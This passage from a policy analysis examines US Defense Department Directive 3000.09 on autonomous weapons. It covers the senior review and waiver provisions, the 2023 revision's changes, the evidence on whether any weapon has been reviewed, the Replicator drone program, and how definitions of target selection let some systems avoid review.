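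If all three approve, engineers complete the munition and testers try it out. Suppose it attacks a weather radar in one test. Engineers trace the error to the image-recognition software, correct it in nine days and repeat the test successfully. The Air Force then requests the second review.

The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment now replaces the research official. This under secretary would need evidence that production munitions have the same software and safety features as the ones that passed the tests. The Air Force would also have to show that it has the people and equipment to monitor the munition in service and notice, for example, when an enemy starts using a new signal. The nine-day correction would be important evidence about reprogramming. Nine days might be fast enough in a long campaign but far too slow against an enemy who changes signals every week, so the officials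 would have to decide which case to plan for.

The Under Secretary for Policy would now need more than a description of how commanders would use the munition. The Air Force would need to provide records of exercises in which real commanders marked search areas, including any in which they chose badly. The lawyers' final review should take account of the mistaken attack on the weather radar. The Vice Chairman would want evidence that ordinary crews, not just the manufacturer's engineers, had used the munition successfully under jamming. Commanders outside the Air Force would also need training that explained where the munition performs badly.

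The officials could approve the munition for some uses and not others. The directive does not describe conditional approvals, but it refers to the "scope" of what the officials approved, which implies that an approval can have limits. In this case, they might approve searches over open desert but not near civilian airports. A substantially different version for use near those airports would then need a new approval.

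### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2023 text, any one of four officials may request a waiver: the three under secretaries who take part in the reviews, or the Vice Chairman. The military services cannot request one themselves, so a service that wants a waiver has to persuade one of the four to ask for it. Human Rights Watch wrote that specific senior officials can waive the review, without distinguishing the four who can only request a waiver from the Deputy Secretary, who decides.

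The Department of Defense's 2012 text was stricter about who could request a waiver. It allowed the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to request one, which most naturally means that all three had to ask together. The 2023 text replaces "and" with "or", and Scharre concludes that, in theory, the approving officials no longer need to agree. An official who expected a colleague to block a weapon could now ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver, which would remove the colleague's veto.

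Under the 2012 text, a waiver also could not lift the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 paragraph contains no such exception. Read literally, it allows a waiver of all "the requirements in this section", including the officials' duty to verify that a legal review has been done.

A waiver of the senior review leaves the legal review in place. Another part of the 2023 directive requires the services and agencies to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to acquire or modify. The department's directives on acquisition and on the law of war also require such reviews, and a waiver under Directive 3000.09 cannot lift their requirements. The service that wants the weapon must still obtain a legal review, but after a waiver no official outside the service has to verify that it has done so as part of the senior review.

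The Deputy Secretary can waive both reviews, so Scharre is right to describe the waiver as an escape clause from the entire approval process. The directive's general standards still apply to weapons that receive a waiver, as they do to weapons exempt from the review.

The directive does not define "urgent military need". The 2012 text used "urgent military operational need", which fits a shortage in a current operation better than a general wish to keep up with a rival. The 2023 text dropped "operational". The directive also does not limit how long a waiver lasts or require the weapon to go through the review once the emergency has passed. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

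Suppose a war begins while the imagined radar-hunting munition is still in testing, before its second review. The Vice Chairman could request a waiver of that review without any under secretary's agreement, and the Deputy Secretary could grant it. The Air Force would still have to finish suitable tests, complete the legal review and train the crews. But the three officials would not have to decide whether one attack on a weather radar and nine days to correct the fault were acceptable.

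## What did the 2023 revision change?

The 2023 revision kept the 2012 directive's two reviews, three approving officials at each, and core definition of an autonomous weapon. It exempted more defensive weapons and gave the officials more to check in the weapons that still need approval. It also moved the military signature down one rank, defined several terms that the 2012 text had not, and dropped a rule about armed drones that lose contact with their operators.

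### Why the Pentagon revised it

Routine deadlines partly determined the revision's timing. As first issued, the 2012 directive would have expired in November 2022 unless the department renewed it within five years. An administrative update in 2017 removed that clause, but the department's general ten-year rule still applied. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, according to Breaking Defense.

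Besides the deadline, the Department of Defense's press release of the same day, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, cited changes in the department and in the world. Since 2012 the department had adopted its AI principles, created the post of chief digital and AI officer, and split its acquisition post in two. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that the war in Ukraine had shown the value of AI-enabled weapons, because jamming can cut off remotely piloted weapons.

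Officials also wanted to clear up confusion. Horowitz told CSIS in 2024 that the revision was "mostly a good governance move". He said people outside the Pentagon suspected it of "building killer robots in the basement", while some people inside thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. The officers Allen quoted support his account of the confusion inside. As an example of the confusion outside, Kahn cites Human Rights Watch, which had called the 2012 directive "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons". The directive banned nothing, and its time limit was a standard feature of Pentagon directives.

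### The two texts side by side

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Military approver | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice Chairman |
| Weapons that can need senior approval | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | Autonomous only |
| Supervised defense of bases and crewed platforms | Exempt if local or onboard | Also exempt if networked from elsewhere |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt |
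| Targets of exempt defensive weapons | Anything except people | Materiel |
| Person who runs the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator" |
| Uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Semi-autonomous weapons must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| "Formal development", "fielding" and "specific target group" | Undefined | Defined |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
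| Modified versions of approved weapons | No explicit rule | New review if the difference is substantial and outside the earlier approval |
| Points to verify | Five before formal development, six before fielding | Seven before each |
| AI | No mention | Must follow the department's AI principles and strategy |
| Testing after the initial operational tests | When the system changes | Also when the operating environment changes |

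Scharre considers the definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification. Without it, a program office could have argued that "all tanks of this model" was a group an operator had selected.

### From the Chairman to the Vice Chairman

Under the 2012 text, the military signature had to come from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior officer. Scharre's note on the approvers mistakenly lists the Vice Chairman under the 2012 text as well as the 2023 one. His later note on the waiver correctly describes authority moving down from the Chairman to the Vice Chairman.

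The practical effect is probably modest. A program no longer needs time from the Chairman, the president's principal military adviser, but it still needs a signature from outside its own service, and the same Joint Staff can prepare the advice for either the Chairman or the Vice Chairman. The Chairman still assesses military requirements for autonomous weapons and writes joint doctrine for them.

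### More defensive weapons escape the review

The change to networked defense affects how a person can stop a weapon that malfunctions. Scharre points out that people near a weapon can shut it down by hand. An operator supervising a distant launcher has to rely on a communications link or on safeguards in the launcher itself. Breaking Defense noted that a more dispersed defense could save lives if an enemy jams American networks before a missile attack, but could also kill people if a launcher fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

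The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is new, and it changed policy even if it affected few weapons in 2023. Scharre's example is an Aegis system on an uncrewed ship. In 2012 the Navy would have needed three signatures before formal development and three more before fielding. Under the 2023 text it needs none if the system meets the exemption's conditions.

The limit on targets changed much less. The 2012 exemption let supervised defensive weapons select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 text allows them to select only "materiel targets". Scharre says the substance is the same, which is true for a gun that intercepts missiles. The new phrase may be slightly narrower, because "materiel" means equipment and may not cover buildings, which the 2012 wording did not exclude. But intercepting an attack rarely involves shooting at buildings.

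Neither wording bans autonomous weapons that target people, which still need senior approval.

### "Human operator" becomes "operator"

The 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon as one that works without further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 text dropped "human" there and in the related definitions, so a "human-supervised" weapon became an "operator-supervised" one. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a scholarly article, disputes Scharre's view that the core of the definition stayed the same, arguing that removing the word changes it, given how autonomous technology is developing.

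Software cannot count as the operator under the directive, because the Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The 2012 glossary also defined an operator as a person, so the word "human" in "human operator" was already redundant. The concern that software might one day count as the operator is stronger outside the Pentagon. According to the article, the United States and five allies put the new definition into draft articles for United Nations talks in March 2023, and the directive's glossary does not govern those drafts.

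A less noticed edit to the same entry, which may matter more, expanded who counts as an operator. The 2012 text covered someone who operated a weapon system, and the 2023 text adds someone who operates a platform. The remote pilot of an armed boat can therefore count as the operator who supervises its gun, even if operating the gun is not the pilot's job.

### Armed drones that lose contact

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they would not select and attack targets that an authorized human operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule, but three other provisions partly serve the same purpose.

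The most important change is that a semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no autonomous mode. A drone built to choose its own targets after losing its communications link has such a mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within its commander's limits, the directive also requires it to stop or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link cannot get input, so it would have to stop. But this requirement applies only when the drone is about to exceed a limit, so it would not cover a drone that finds a new target well inside its permitted time and area. The glossary still lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure that designers and testers must guard against.

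Suppose an operator selects a truck as a drone's target and the enemy then jams the link. When the drone arrives, the truck has gone, but a similar one is parked nearby. Under the 2012 rule, the drone's designers had to make sure it would not attack the second truck. Under the 2023 text, the drone counts as autonomous and needs senior approval only if the service intended it to attack the second truck. If the software is capable of that attack but the service did not intend it, the drone remains exempt, and only the general standards on testing and failures guard against the attack.

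The 2012 text let the senior officials approve semi-autonomous weapons that fell outside its policies, presumably including drones that broke this rule, so the old rule was not an absolute ban either. The 2023 revision removed a specific instruction to engineers about the most predictable failure of a remotely piloted weapon.

Deleting the rule suits a military that expects its communications to be jammed. Horowitz told CSIS that autonomy was one way to deal with the electronic warfare in Ukraine. Allen replied that a remotely piloted weapon with a jammed link is either useless or autonomous, and Horowitz agreed. The drafters may still have removed the rule for a different reason.

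The newly exempt guns on uncrewed vehicles have the same partial protection as networked defenses, because operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon even "in the event of a weapon system failure". Readers must infer how the directive applies when the communications link is lost, which the 2012 rule for semi-autonomous drones covered explicitly.

### When the reviews take place

The 2012 text required approval before "formal development" and before "fielding" but defined neither. A program on one of the faster acquisition routes could argue that it had never entered formal development, and a unit that took a prototype into combat could argue that it was experimenting with the weapon, not fielding it.

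The definition of fielding closes the second gap because it covers any operational use, whatever the acquisition route. The definition of formal development works less well for fast programs because, except for major programs, it depends on the end of the technology maturation phase. If a program skips that phase, the date of its first senior review is unclear. The program would still need the second review before anyone used the weapon in operations.

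The revision also made the treatment of modified weapons more explicit. Kahn emphasizes that an existing weapon now needs review if the department adds autonomous functions to it. The 2012 text already implied this, since it covered autonomous weapons regardless of origin and barred combatant commanders from modifying weapons beyond the exemptions without approval. The 2023 revision added a rule on modifying weapons that officials have already approved, which Scharre calls "particularly consequential". Without that rule, a service could have treated one approval as permanent.

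### More for the officials to check

The 11 requirements that Allen counted in the 2012 text became 14. The revision added the point about risks to non-targets, which applies before formal development, and the point about AI, which applies at both reviews. It also made several older points stricter. For example, the 2012 text required designs that minimized the probability "or" consequences of failures, and the 2023 text changed "or" to "and". Read literally, the 2012 wording could have allowed a weapon that failed rarely but disastrously.

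The 2023 revision added geographic and other constraints to the 2012 text, which limited engagements only in time. Scharre correctly concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and area, but the commander sets the bounds. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a search of an entire sea could comply if the commander intended it.

Each of the three officials must now verify compliance with the AI principles. The principles themselves were not new obligations. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) reports Horowitz as saying at the launch that every system using AI has to follow them, whether or not it is a weapon. The directive also requires the research under secretary and the chief digital and AI officer to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Such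 requirements matter because it is hard to know what evidence would show that, for example, a radar-hunting munition is "equitable".

A related design rule requires that relevant personnel be able to understand, audit and explain a weapon's technologies and data sources to an "appropriate" degree. It applies to every weapon under the directive, with or without AI. Scharre links the rule to deep neural networks, which underlie most recent progress in AI and are often hard to explain. These networks began to advance rapidly in 2012, too late to influence the directive's original text.

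The 2012 text required new tests only after changes to the system. The 2023 text also requires the service to monitor the environment for changes that call for more testing, because a weapon can become unsafe even if nobody has altered it. For example, a missile might recognize warships by their shape. If the enemy starts to disguise warships as merchant vessels, or merchant vessels begin to carry similar equipment, test results from two years earlier no longer show how well the missile tells them apart.

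The 2023 revision requires that systems can be reprogrammed rapidly, so that engineers can fix problems once they are noticed. A sealed munition whose software nobody could update in storage might have passed the 2012 review but would have great difficulty passing the 2023 one.

The 2023 revision also loosened the rules for retesting changed software. The 2012 text required tests of each new operating state and a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken functions that used to work. The 2023 text calls for "appropriate" testing by the best available methods, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. Scharre welcomes the flexibility because the technology changes so fast. The flexibility lets testers adopt better methods, but it also makes the thoroughness of retesting depend heavily on one office.

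### A clarification, a green light or the same loopholes?

The 2023 revision changed who approves a weapon, what they must verify and which weapons they review, although officials presented it as a minor update. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Pentagon's own news story, quoted an unnamed official who called it "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz told reporters that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements". He was explaining, correctly, that the new working group would not make the decisions, but his statement is inaccurate as a description of the whole revision.

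*Exploring the 2023 US Directive* also quotes Horowitz as saying that every change responded to a question about the original. That may be true, but answering a question can still change the policy. If the Navy had asked whether a robot ship could carry a gun that defended it automatically, the answer under the 2012 directive would have been "only with senior approval". The drafters replaced that answer rather than explaining it more clearly.

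Horowitz himself wrote in 2025 that the main misunderstandings had persisted after the revision, including the belief that the directive requires a human in the loop.

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, thought the new text was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". He told Breaking Defense that the old directive was more ambiguous and that the new one "makes it easier". He is right about a supervised gun on a robot boat, because the gun no longer needs the review. The program manager of an offensive weapon, such as a radar-hunting munition, now knows where to send the request and whom to ask for advice, but must show that the weapon meets more requirements, and the reviewers still have no deadline for answering. Klare's reading fits best if uncertainty was the main obstacle before 2023. Kahn reports that some leaders treated the old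 review as a barrier, which suggests that uncertainty was at least one of the obstacles.

Human Rights Watch said the 2023 directive kept the significant loopholes of the 2012 version, above all the waiver. It also objected that the directive still did not explain what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The text supports both complaints, and the group understated the problem with the waiver, because the 2023 wording lets a single official request a waiver.

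The group's complaint that the revision deleted references to "control" is weaker. Its example is a passage about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which concerned hijacking, not human control over the use of force. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners that the drafters removed the word for technical accuracy and because it had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Elsewhere, the new text refers to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which covers hijacking and lesser kinds of tampering. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires "operator control" over the choice of targets instead of the "human control" required in 2012, but the operator is still a person.

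The group also noted that "shall" had become "will" throughout, which could suggest a weaker duty. The official attributed this to the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall". The 2012 text already used "will" for some of its most important requirements, including the one on testing.

A surveillance drone that gains missiles is semi-autonomous if an operator still selects every target, so it does not need senior review. Human Rights Watch was therefore too generous when it suggested that the new rules on modified weapons might answer the criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first used them, unarmed, for surveillance.

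## Has any weapon gone through the review?

No weapon had gone through the senior review by September 2022, almost ten years after the Pentagon created it. It is unclear whether any has done so since. In August 2023 an official said that the process had started but was classified, and over the next few months the department refused to say more.

### Three denials, 2019 to 2022

The first clear public answer followed a dispute over an Army program. In early 2019 the Army advertised for help with ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, which it hoped would let combat vehicle crews find and engage targets at least three times faster. The program's name and the advertisement's wording led to headlines about killing machines. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) raised the question of whether the directive's waiver meant that secret programs could already include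 lethal AI. The answer was no, according to a statement from Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

Smith's word "required" excludes any weapon the department might have exempted from the review, rightly or wrongly, and could also exclude any weapon that received a waiver.

Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the directive, gave the next answer at a symposium in Washington on May 17, 2022 (Air Force Times, *Time is now to reconsider autonomous weapons rules, Horowitz says*). FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that he confirmed no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review process. This is the reporter's paraphrase, so it would be unwise to read much into "complete". Horowitz had joined the Pentagon only the month before, so he must have relied on colleagues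 or files for the previous nine years. But he spoke on the record, and his office would have known about any such review.

The firmest statement came from the Congressional Research Service, which told Congress in a September 2022 briefing that no weapon had gone through the review, because the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons. But the same briefing explained that the 2012 directive also required the review for some supervised and semi-autonomous weapons. The lack of fully autonomous weapons therefore does not prove that no weapon needed the review.

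By November 2022 the research service had softened the sentence to say that no weapon "is known to have gone through" the review. Human Rights Watch quotes this version as a 2019 finding, but its footnote cites the November 2022 update. The analyst may have changed the wording only out of caution, being unable to see every classified program.

The three sources are probably not independent, since the research service likely relied on the department, but they agree and none indicates an exception. If they are right, the senior officials had also not refused a weapon by 2022, because a refused weapon would have triggered the process.

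### From "none" to "no comment"

The department stopped answering this question within days of issuing the new directive on January 25, 2023. At a January 30 briefing, campaigners asked whether any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 text. An unnamed official replied that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch. He added that officials were "constantly having conversations" about whether particular weapons should have a review. The campaigners had not asked about a particular weapon, and answering "no", as Smith had in 2019, would not have identified one.

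Horowitz gave reporters a similar reply that summer. Then, at a defense technology conference in August 2023, a senior department expert on autonomy and AI said more. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* does not name the expert, but quotes them as saying that "we have started that" process, that it was "not unclassified", and that the rigor of the new text "is being put into practice".

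The expert's statement is the best public evidence that the review has come into use, but it can be read in at least two ways. The expert may have meant that the three officials, or the working group that assists them, had begun to consider an actual weapon, or that the department had set up the new procedure and was determining which weapons needed review. The remark about security classification fits the first reading better, because the procedure is public. Neither reading implies that the officials had approved anything.

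In September a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review "with regard to any particular weapon system". When the reporter asked again, and asked whether silence was now official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add about weapons that had gone through the review or were going through it, and gave no reason. In November a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

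The refusals are weak evidence that the department had something to hide, because a military may want its rivals to guess. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense in 2019 that Bob Work, the former deputy secretary, had said "we want our adversaries to wonder what's behind the black curtain". Refusing to comment also works only if officials do it every time. If they denied having reviewed any weapon until the first review and then stopped answering, the change would reveal the review. The department had already issued denials, so its change of practice in January 2023 invites the suspicion that a review had taken place.

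### Statements since 2024

Later statements say less about the review, and more of them come from outside the department. By January 2025 the Congressional Research Service had dropped its sentence about the review. It had once told Congress that the United States did not have lethal autonomous weapons, but now wrote that the country was "not known to currently have" them. In March 2026 it wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or had already developed them. The officials had evidently not announced the approval of one either, since that would have been a confirmation.

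In May 2025, after leaving the Pentagon, Horowitz published an article that explains the review at length but does not say whether any weapon had been through it. His one example of an autonomous weapon in service is the Phalanx, which is exempt. His other examples are hypothetical: a missile that searches for its own target, an autonomous tank, and a later generation of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft that attacks enemy bombers without a pilot's approval. The omission is consistent with either answer, because a former official could not disclose a classified weapon.

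In the summer of 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Taken literally, this would mean that American forces had never used a weapon of the kind the review is meant for, but the official seems to have been repeating a common mistake about the policy, not describing which weapons the department had approved. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and in 2019 Smith had advised a reporter not to use the phrase "human in the loop" for the department's requirements.

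There is therefore good evidence that the review was never triggered up to 2022. Any claim that it has been triggered rarely or never since then is a guess. Congress has ordered annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which should show whether it has been triggered.

### Replicator

Replicator was the program most likely to have needed the review. It was a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones and other uncrewed systems within two years, announced on August 28, 2023 by Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had signed the revised directive that January. The systems were meant to counter China's advantage in numbers and to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Bajak reported that Replicator was expected to speed up hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons.

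Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and under the directive's definitions she was right. A drone can fly itself without choosing its own targets, and it might need the senior officials' approval only if it does choose them.

This chronology comes mainly from *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman 2026), an insiders' history that Hicks wrote with her former speechwriter. The military services and other parts of the department nominated systems, and Hicks approved the first group shortly before Christmas 2023. The department announced that group in early May 2024, and forces received the first deliveries a few weeks later. Hicks approved a second group that summer. A former military official at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated the work, said that by June 2025 "hundreds" of systems had been delivered and thousands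 more were on contract. Later that year Replicator moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

Hicks was approving systems for faster purchase, not conducting senior reviews, and the deputy secretary is not one of the officials who approve weapons under the directive. If any system in the first deliveries was an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, three other officials had to approve its fielding by about May 2024, or Hicks had to waive the requirement.

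The main text of the history mentions neither the directive nor the review, though it details budgets, congressional committees, press coverage and even the choice of name. The omission is a little surprising in an article about getting autonomous systems through the Pentagon quickly, since the review is the one approval process designed for autonomous weapons. Perhaps no system needed review, or perhaps some did and the writers could not discuss it, because the Pentagon's security reviewers cleared the article before publication. If a review had held up a Replicator system, the delay would have been an obvious example of the obstacles the article describes, but it would also have been classified.

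Horowitz's account of his office's role is weak evidence that there was no review. CSIS asked him about that role in January 2024, a few weeks after Hicks approved the first group of systems. He described matching the systems to the National Defense Strategy and helping to identify the most important capabilities. He did not list handling requests for senior review, although those requests would have come to his office and he discussed the review itself later in the interview.

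Some of the officials in charge of Replicator were also in charge of the review. Admiral Christopher Grady chaired Replicator's oversight group with Hicks. As Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he was also one of the three approvers at both stages of the senior review. Horowitz advised Hicks's staff on whether enough suitable systems were close to ready. The overlap could have helped the directive work, because officials who knew the rules could notice early that a drone needed review. It also meant that one of the three approvers had publicly committed himself to fielding thousands of systems by a deadline. Grady could have requested a waiver and Hicks could have granted it, but nothing in their history suggests that they did.

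The second group of systems was more likely to raise the question. It focused on software that lets different kinds of drones communicate and work together in heavily contested areas, and it also included cheap long-range strike weapons. A long-range weapon that loses its link can still attack a target its operator chose before launch. But if the software lets a group of drones find new targets and divide them up after losing their link, the drones are autonomous weapons, and no exemption covers that kind of attack. Hicks and Sherman do not say which design the department bought.

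Replicator 2, a follow-on program to defend bases and troops against small drones, is less likely to have needed the review because the exemption for supervised local defense could cover its weapons.

Hicks and Sherman write that they decided early on never to publish some details of Replicator, and in the spring of 2024 the department completed a classification guide for the program. Such secrecy would naturally extend to the review, because if the department revealed that a drone had been through it, China would learn that the drone can choose its own targets, or at least that the department had wanted it to.

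### Why there were no reviews before 2023

Smith, Horowitz and the Congressional Research Service all said there had been no reviews, but only the research service gave a reason. Breaking Defense concluded in early 2023 that Smith's statement meant either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that any that did had received a waiver. Other explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

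The simplest explanation, and the one the research service gave, is that no program required the review. This fits what is known of the period. The most advanced autonomous aircraft and ships were still experimental, and the defensive systems that entered service, such as the Army's active protection systems for tanks, resembled those the directive exempts. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, told Bajak in 2023 that the department's AI mostly helped people make sense of a battle and that "there's no AI running around on its own."

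There was also little demand for such weapons. Breaking Defense's reporter wrote in 2019 that every officer and official he had asked, over at least eight years, wanted AI to help people, not replace them. Officials have reason to tell a journalist this whether or not it is true, but if it is true, it would explain why the services did not propose such weapons. That explanation is weaker for more recent years. By late 2023, Bajak found that few Pentagon officials, scientists or industry experts disputed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years.

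A less innocent explanation is that programs would have qualified for review if their designers or owners had not deliberately kept them exempt. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, reported that engineers were designing new weapons to require a person's approval before using lethal force, although only minor modifications would let the weapons act without it. To outsiders, ATLAS could look like an example. After the outcry, the Army added a paragraph to its advertisement promising to follow the directive and insisted that a person would always make the final decision to fire, but it did not change the program itself. Russell argued that other countries would judge such a program by what it could become.

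The evidence shows that programs kept a person in the decision, but not that they did so to escape the review. A service might want a person to approve each attack because the software is unreliable, or because its officers think it right. In that case the directive has not failed. Horowitz similarly describes the current Collaborative Combat Aircraft as a drone that flies itself while a human pilot oversees its use of force. A program would be avoiding the review only if its main reason for removing an autonomous mode it wanted, or for calling a weapon semi-autonomous because of how operators were supposed to use it, was to avoid needing the senior officials' approval.

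Or the review may have discouraged people from proposing weapons. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that myths about the directive were holding back autonomy because of "fear of bureaucratic constraints, rather than the state of the technology". His account is credible because he spent years answering the services' questions about the policy, and it matches Kahn's report that some leaders treated the review as a barrier. The 2012 process was also hard to use. Scharre told Breaking Defense that it had been unclear whom to talk to or how to start a review, and in September 2022 the department was reportedly still working on a handbook to guide senior leaders through one.

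However, Horowitz does not name a weapon that a service abandoned for this reason. He also does not separate the fear of officers who wrongly think the directive bans autonomous weapons from that of officers who understand it but decide that six approvals are not worth the trouble. A clearer text could correct the first group's misunderstanding, but the second group is stopped by the review itself.

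Hicks and Sherman give other reasons why uncrewed systems developed slowly. They blame resistance within the services, budgets fixed years in advance, a weak American drone industry and the many offices that could each block a program. One of their examples is a Navy plan for a carrier-based attack drone, which ended up as a refueling tanker. Their team counted more than 40 barriers to innovation across the department, and the directive is not among those the article names. Hicks signed the 2023 text as deputy secretary, so the omission suggests that she did not see the review as an important deterrent. But the article covers drones of every kind, most of which would never have needed the review.

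The department could have waived the review for some weapons, but there is little evidence that it did. Smith's wording does not strictly rule out a waiver, and neither would a statement that no weapon had "gone through" the review. But Breaking Defense presented her statement as the answer to a question about waivers, so it would be badly misleading if the department had granted any. Before 2023, a waiver also seems to have required a joint request from three senior officials, so it would not have been an easy way to avoid them. And if the research service was right that the country was developing no lethal autonomous weapons, there was no lethal, fully autonomous weapon that needed a waiver.

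Secret reviews are the least likely explanation for the lack of known reviews before 2023, because they would mean the official denials were false. They explain the later official silence much better, and the expert who spoke in August 2023 came close to saying so.

The most likely explanation for the first decade is that few programs were close to needing approval for an autonomous weapon, most designs left the choice of targets to a person, and confusion about the directive probably discouraged some officers from asking for designs that didn't. Public statements don't show how much each factor contributed, but some internal records would help.

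| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No program qualified | Program files showing that no autonomous weapon outside the exemptions came close to formal development or fielding | A weapon in service that selects its own targets and fits no exemption |
| Programs stayed exempt by design or label | Early designs with an autonomous mode that the program removed to avoid review; exemption decisions that conflict with test results | Design papers that give safety or military reasons for keeping a person in the decision |
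| The prospect of review deterred proposals | Messages or budget papers in which a service dropped an idea because of the review | Papers showing that services dropped such ideas over cost or immature technology |
| Officials used waivers | Requests to the deputy secretary, and signed waivers | A complete list of the deputy secretary's decisions with no waiver on it |
| Reviews were secret | Classified requests, working group papers or signed decisions | A count of zero that explicitly includes classified programs |

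Evidence that the review deters proposals would be the hardest to find, because an officer who decides not to propose a weapon may never write down why. Waivers and reviews should leave signed papers in a few offices. The department could publish a yearly count of requests, approvals, refusals and waivers without naming any weapon, and in 2019 Smith in effect reported that there had been no reviews. Publishing a count of one would be more awkward, because other countries would learn that the United States had at least considered building a weapon of this kind.

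## Do the definitions let important systems avoid the review?

The definitions do let important systems avoid the review. A missile can search for an enemy fleet, choose one ship in it and attack while out of contact with any person, and still need no senior approval, provided an operator selected that fleet first. Software that recommends targets can also stay outside the review, however much people rely on it. Both results follow from the directive's own definitions, so a military service needs no waiver or misleading label. How much these exclusions matter depends on what an operator contributes by "selecting" a target.

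### What it means to select a target

The 2012 directive defined target selection as the "determination" that forces are to engage a target. The 2023 text changed the word to "identification", which made the definition less clear. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets by itself, as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select them. If selecting also means identifying, the weapon may do by itself the same act that the operator must control. The drafters presumably meant that a person decides what to attack and the machine only recognizes it, but the glossary does not make this explicit.

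The best-known critique of the line, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Gubrud 2015), predates the new wording. Gubrud asked whether an operator was supposed to specify a target by name, type, location, physical description or behavior, and worried that the answers would become more permissive as the technology advanced. The 2023 definition of a specific target group answered part of his question, because a type of target is no longer enough.

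Paul Scharre, who led the 2012 drafting group, and Michael Horowitz, the official later responsible for the 2023 text, had defended the distinction two months before Gubrud's article. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), they wrote that a person who launches a guided missile knows which specific targets it will attack and has decided to destroy them, whereas a person who launches a loitering munition, which circles an area looking for something to hit, knows only the area and the class of target.

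Gubrud replied that a missile out of contact must still decide whether an object is the target the operator chose. Its computer compares radar and infrared signals with a database and scores the match. Engineers can set a high threshold for that score, but if they required certainty, the missile would never hit anything. Gubrud considers a weapon autonomous if it completes an attack without further human intervention. In his view, hitting the intended target shows only that the weapon has not malfunctioned.

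His argument is strong when applied to accidents. The review is meant to prevent unintended engagements, and a semi-autonomous missile can mistake a cruise liner for a cruiser just as an autonomous one can. But the operator's knowledge reduces the risk. Someone who has chosen a particular fleet can check for merchant ships nearby before launching, while someone who has chosen only "enemy cruisers, anywhere in this sea" has to check a much larger area.

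### One drone, six answers

A weapon's classification can change with its intended use, its software mode or its crew's tactics, even if the hardware stays the same. The table applies the 2023 definitions to an imagined attack drone that can recognize armored vehicles.

| How the service intends to use the drone | Classification | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks each vehicle on a screen, and the drone steers itself into it | Semi-autonomous | No |
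| An operator picks a particular column of vehicles, and the drone chooses one of them | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A crew launches the drone at a vehicle it has located, and the camera switches on when probably only that vehicle is in view | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone's software could search for targets alone, but the service intends operators to select every target | Semi-autonomous | No |
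| The drone hunts for any tank in an area, and an operator can call off an attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The drone hunts for any tank in an area, out of contact | Autonomous | Yes |

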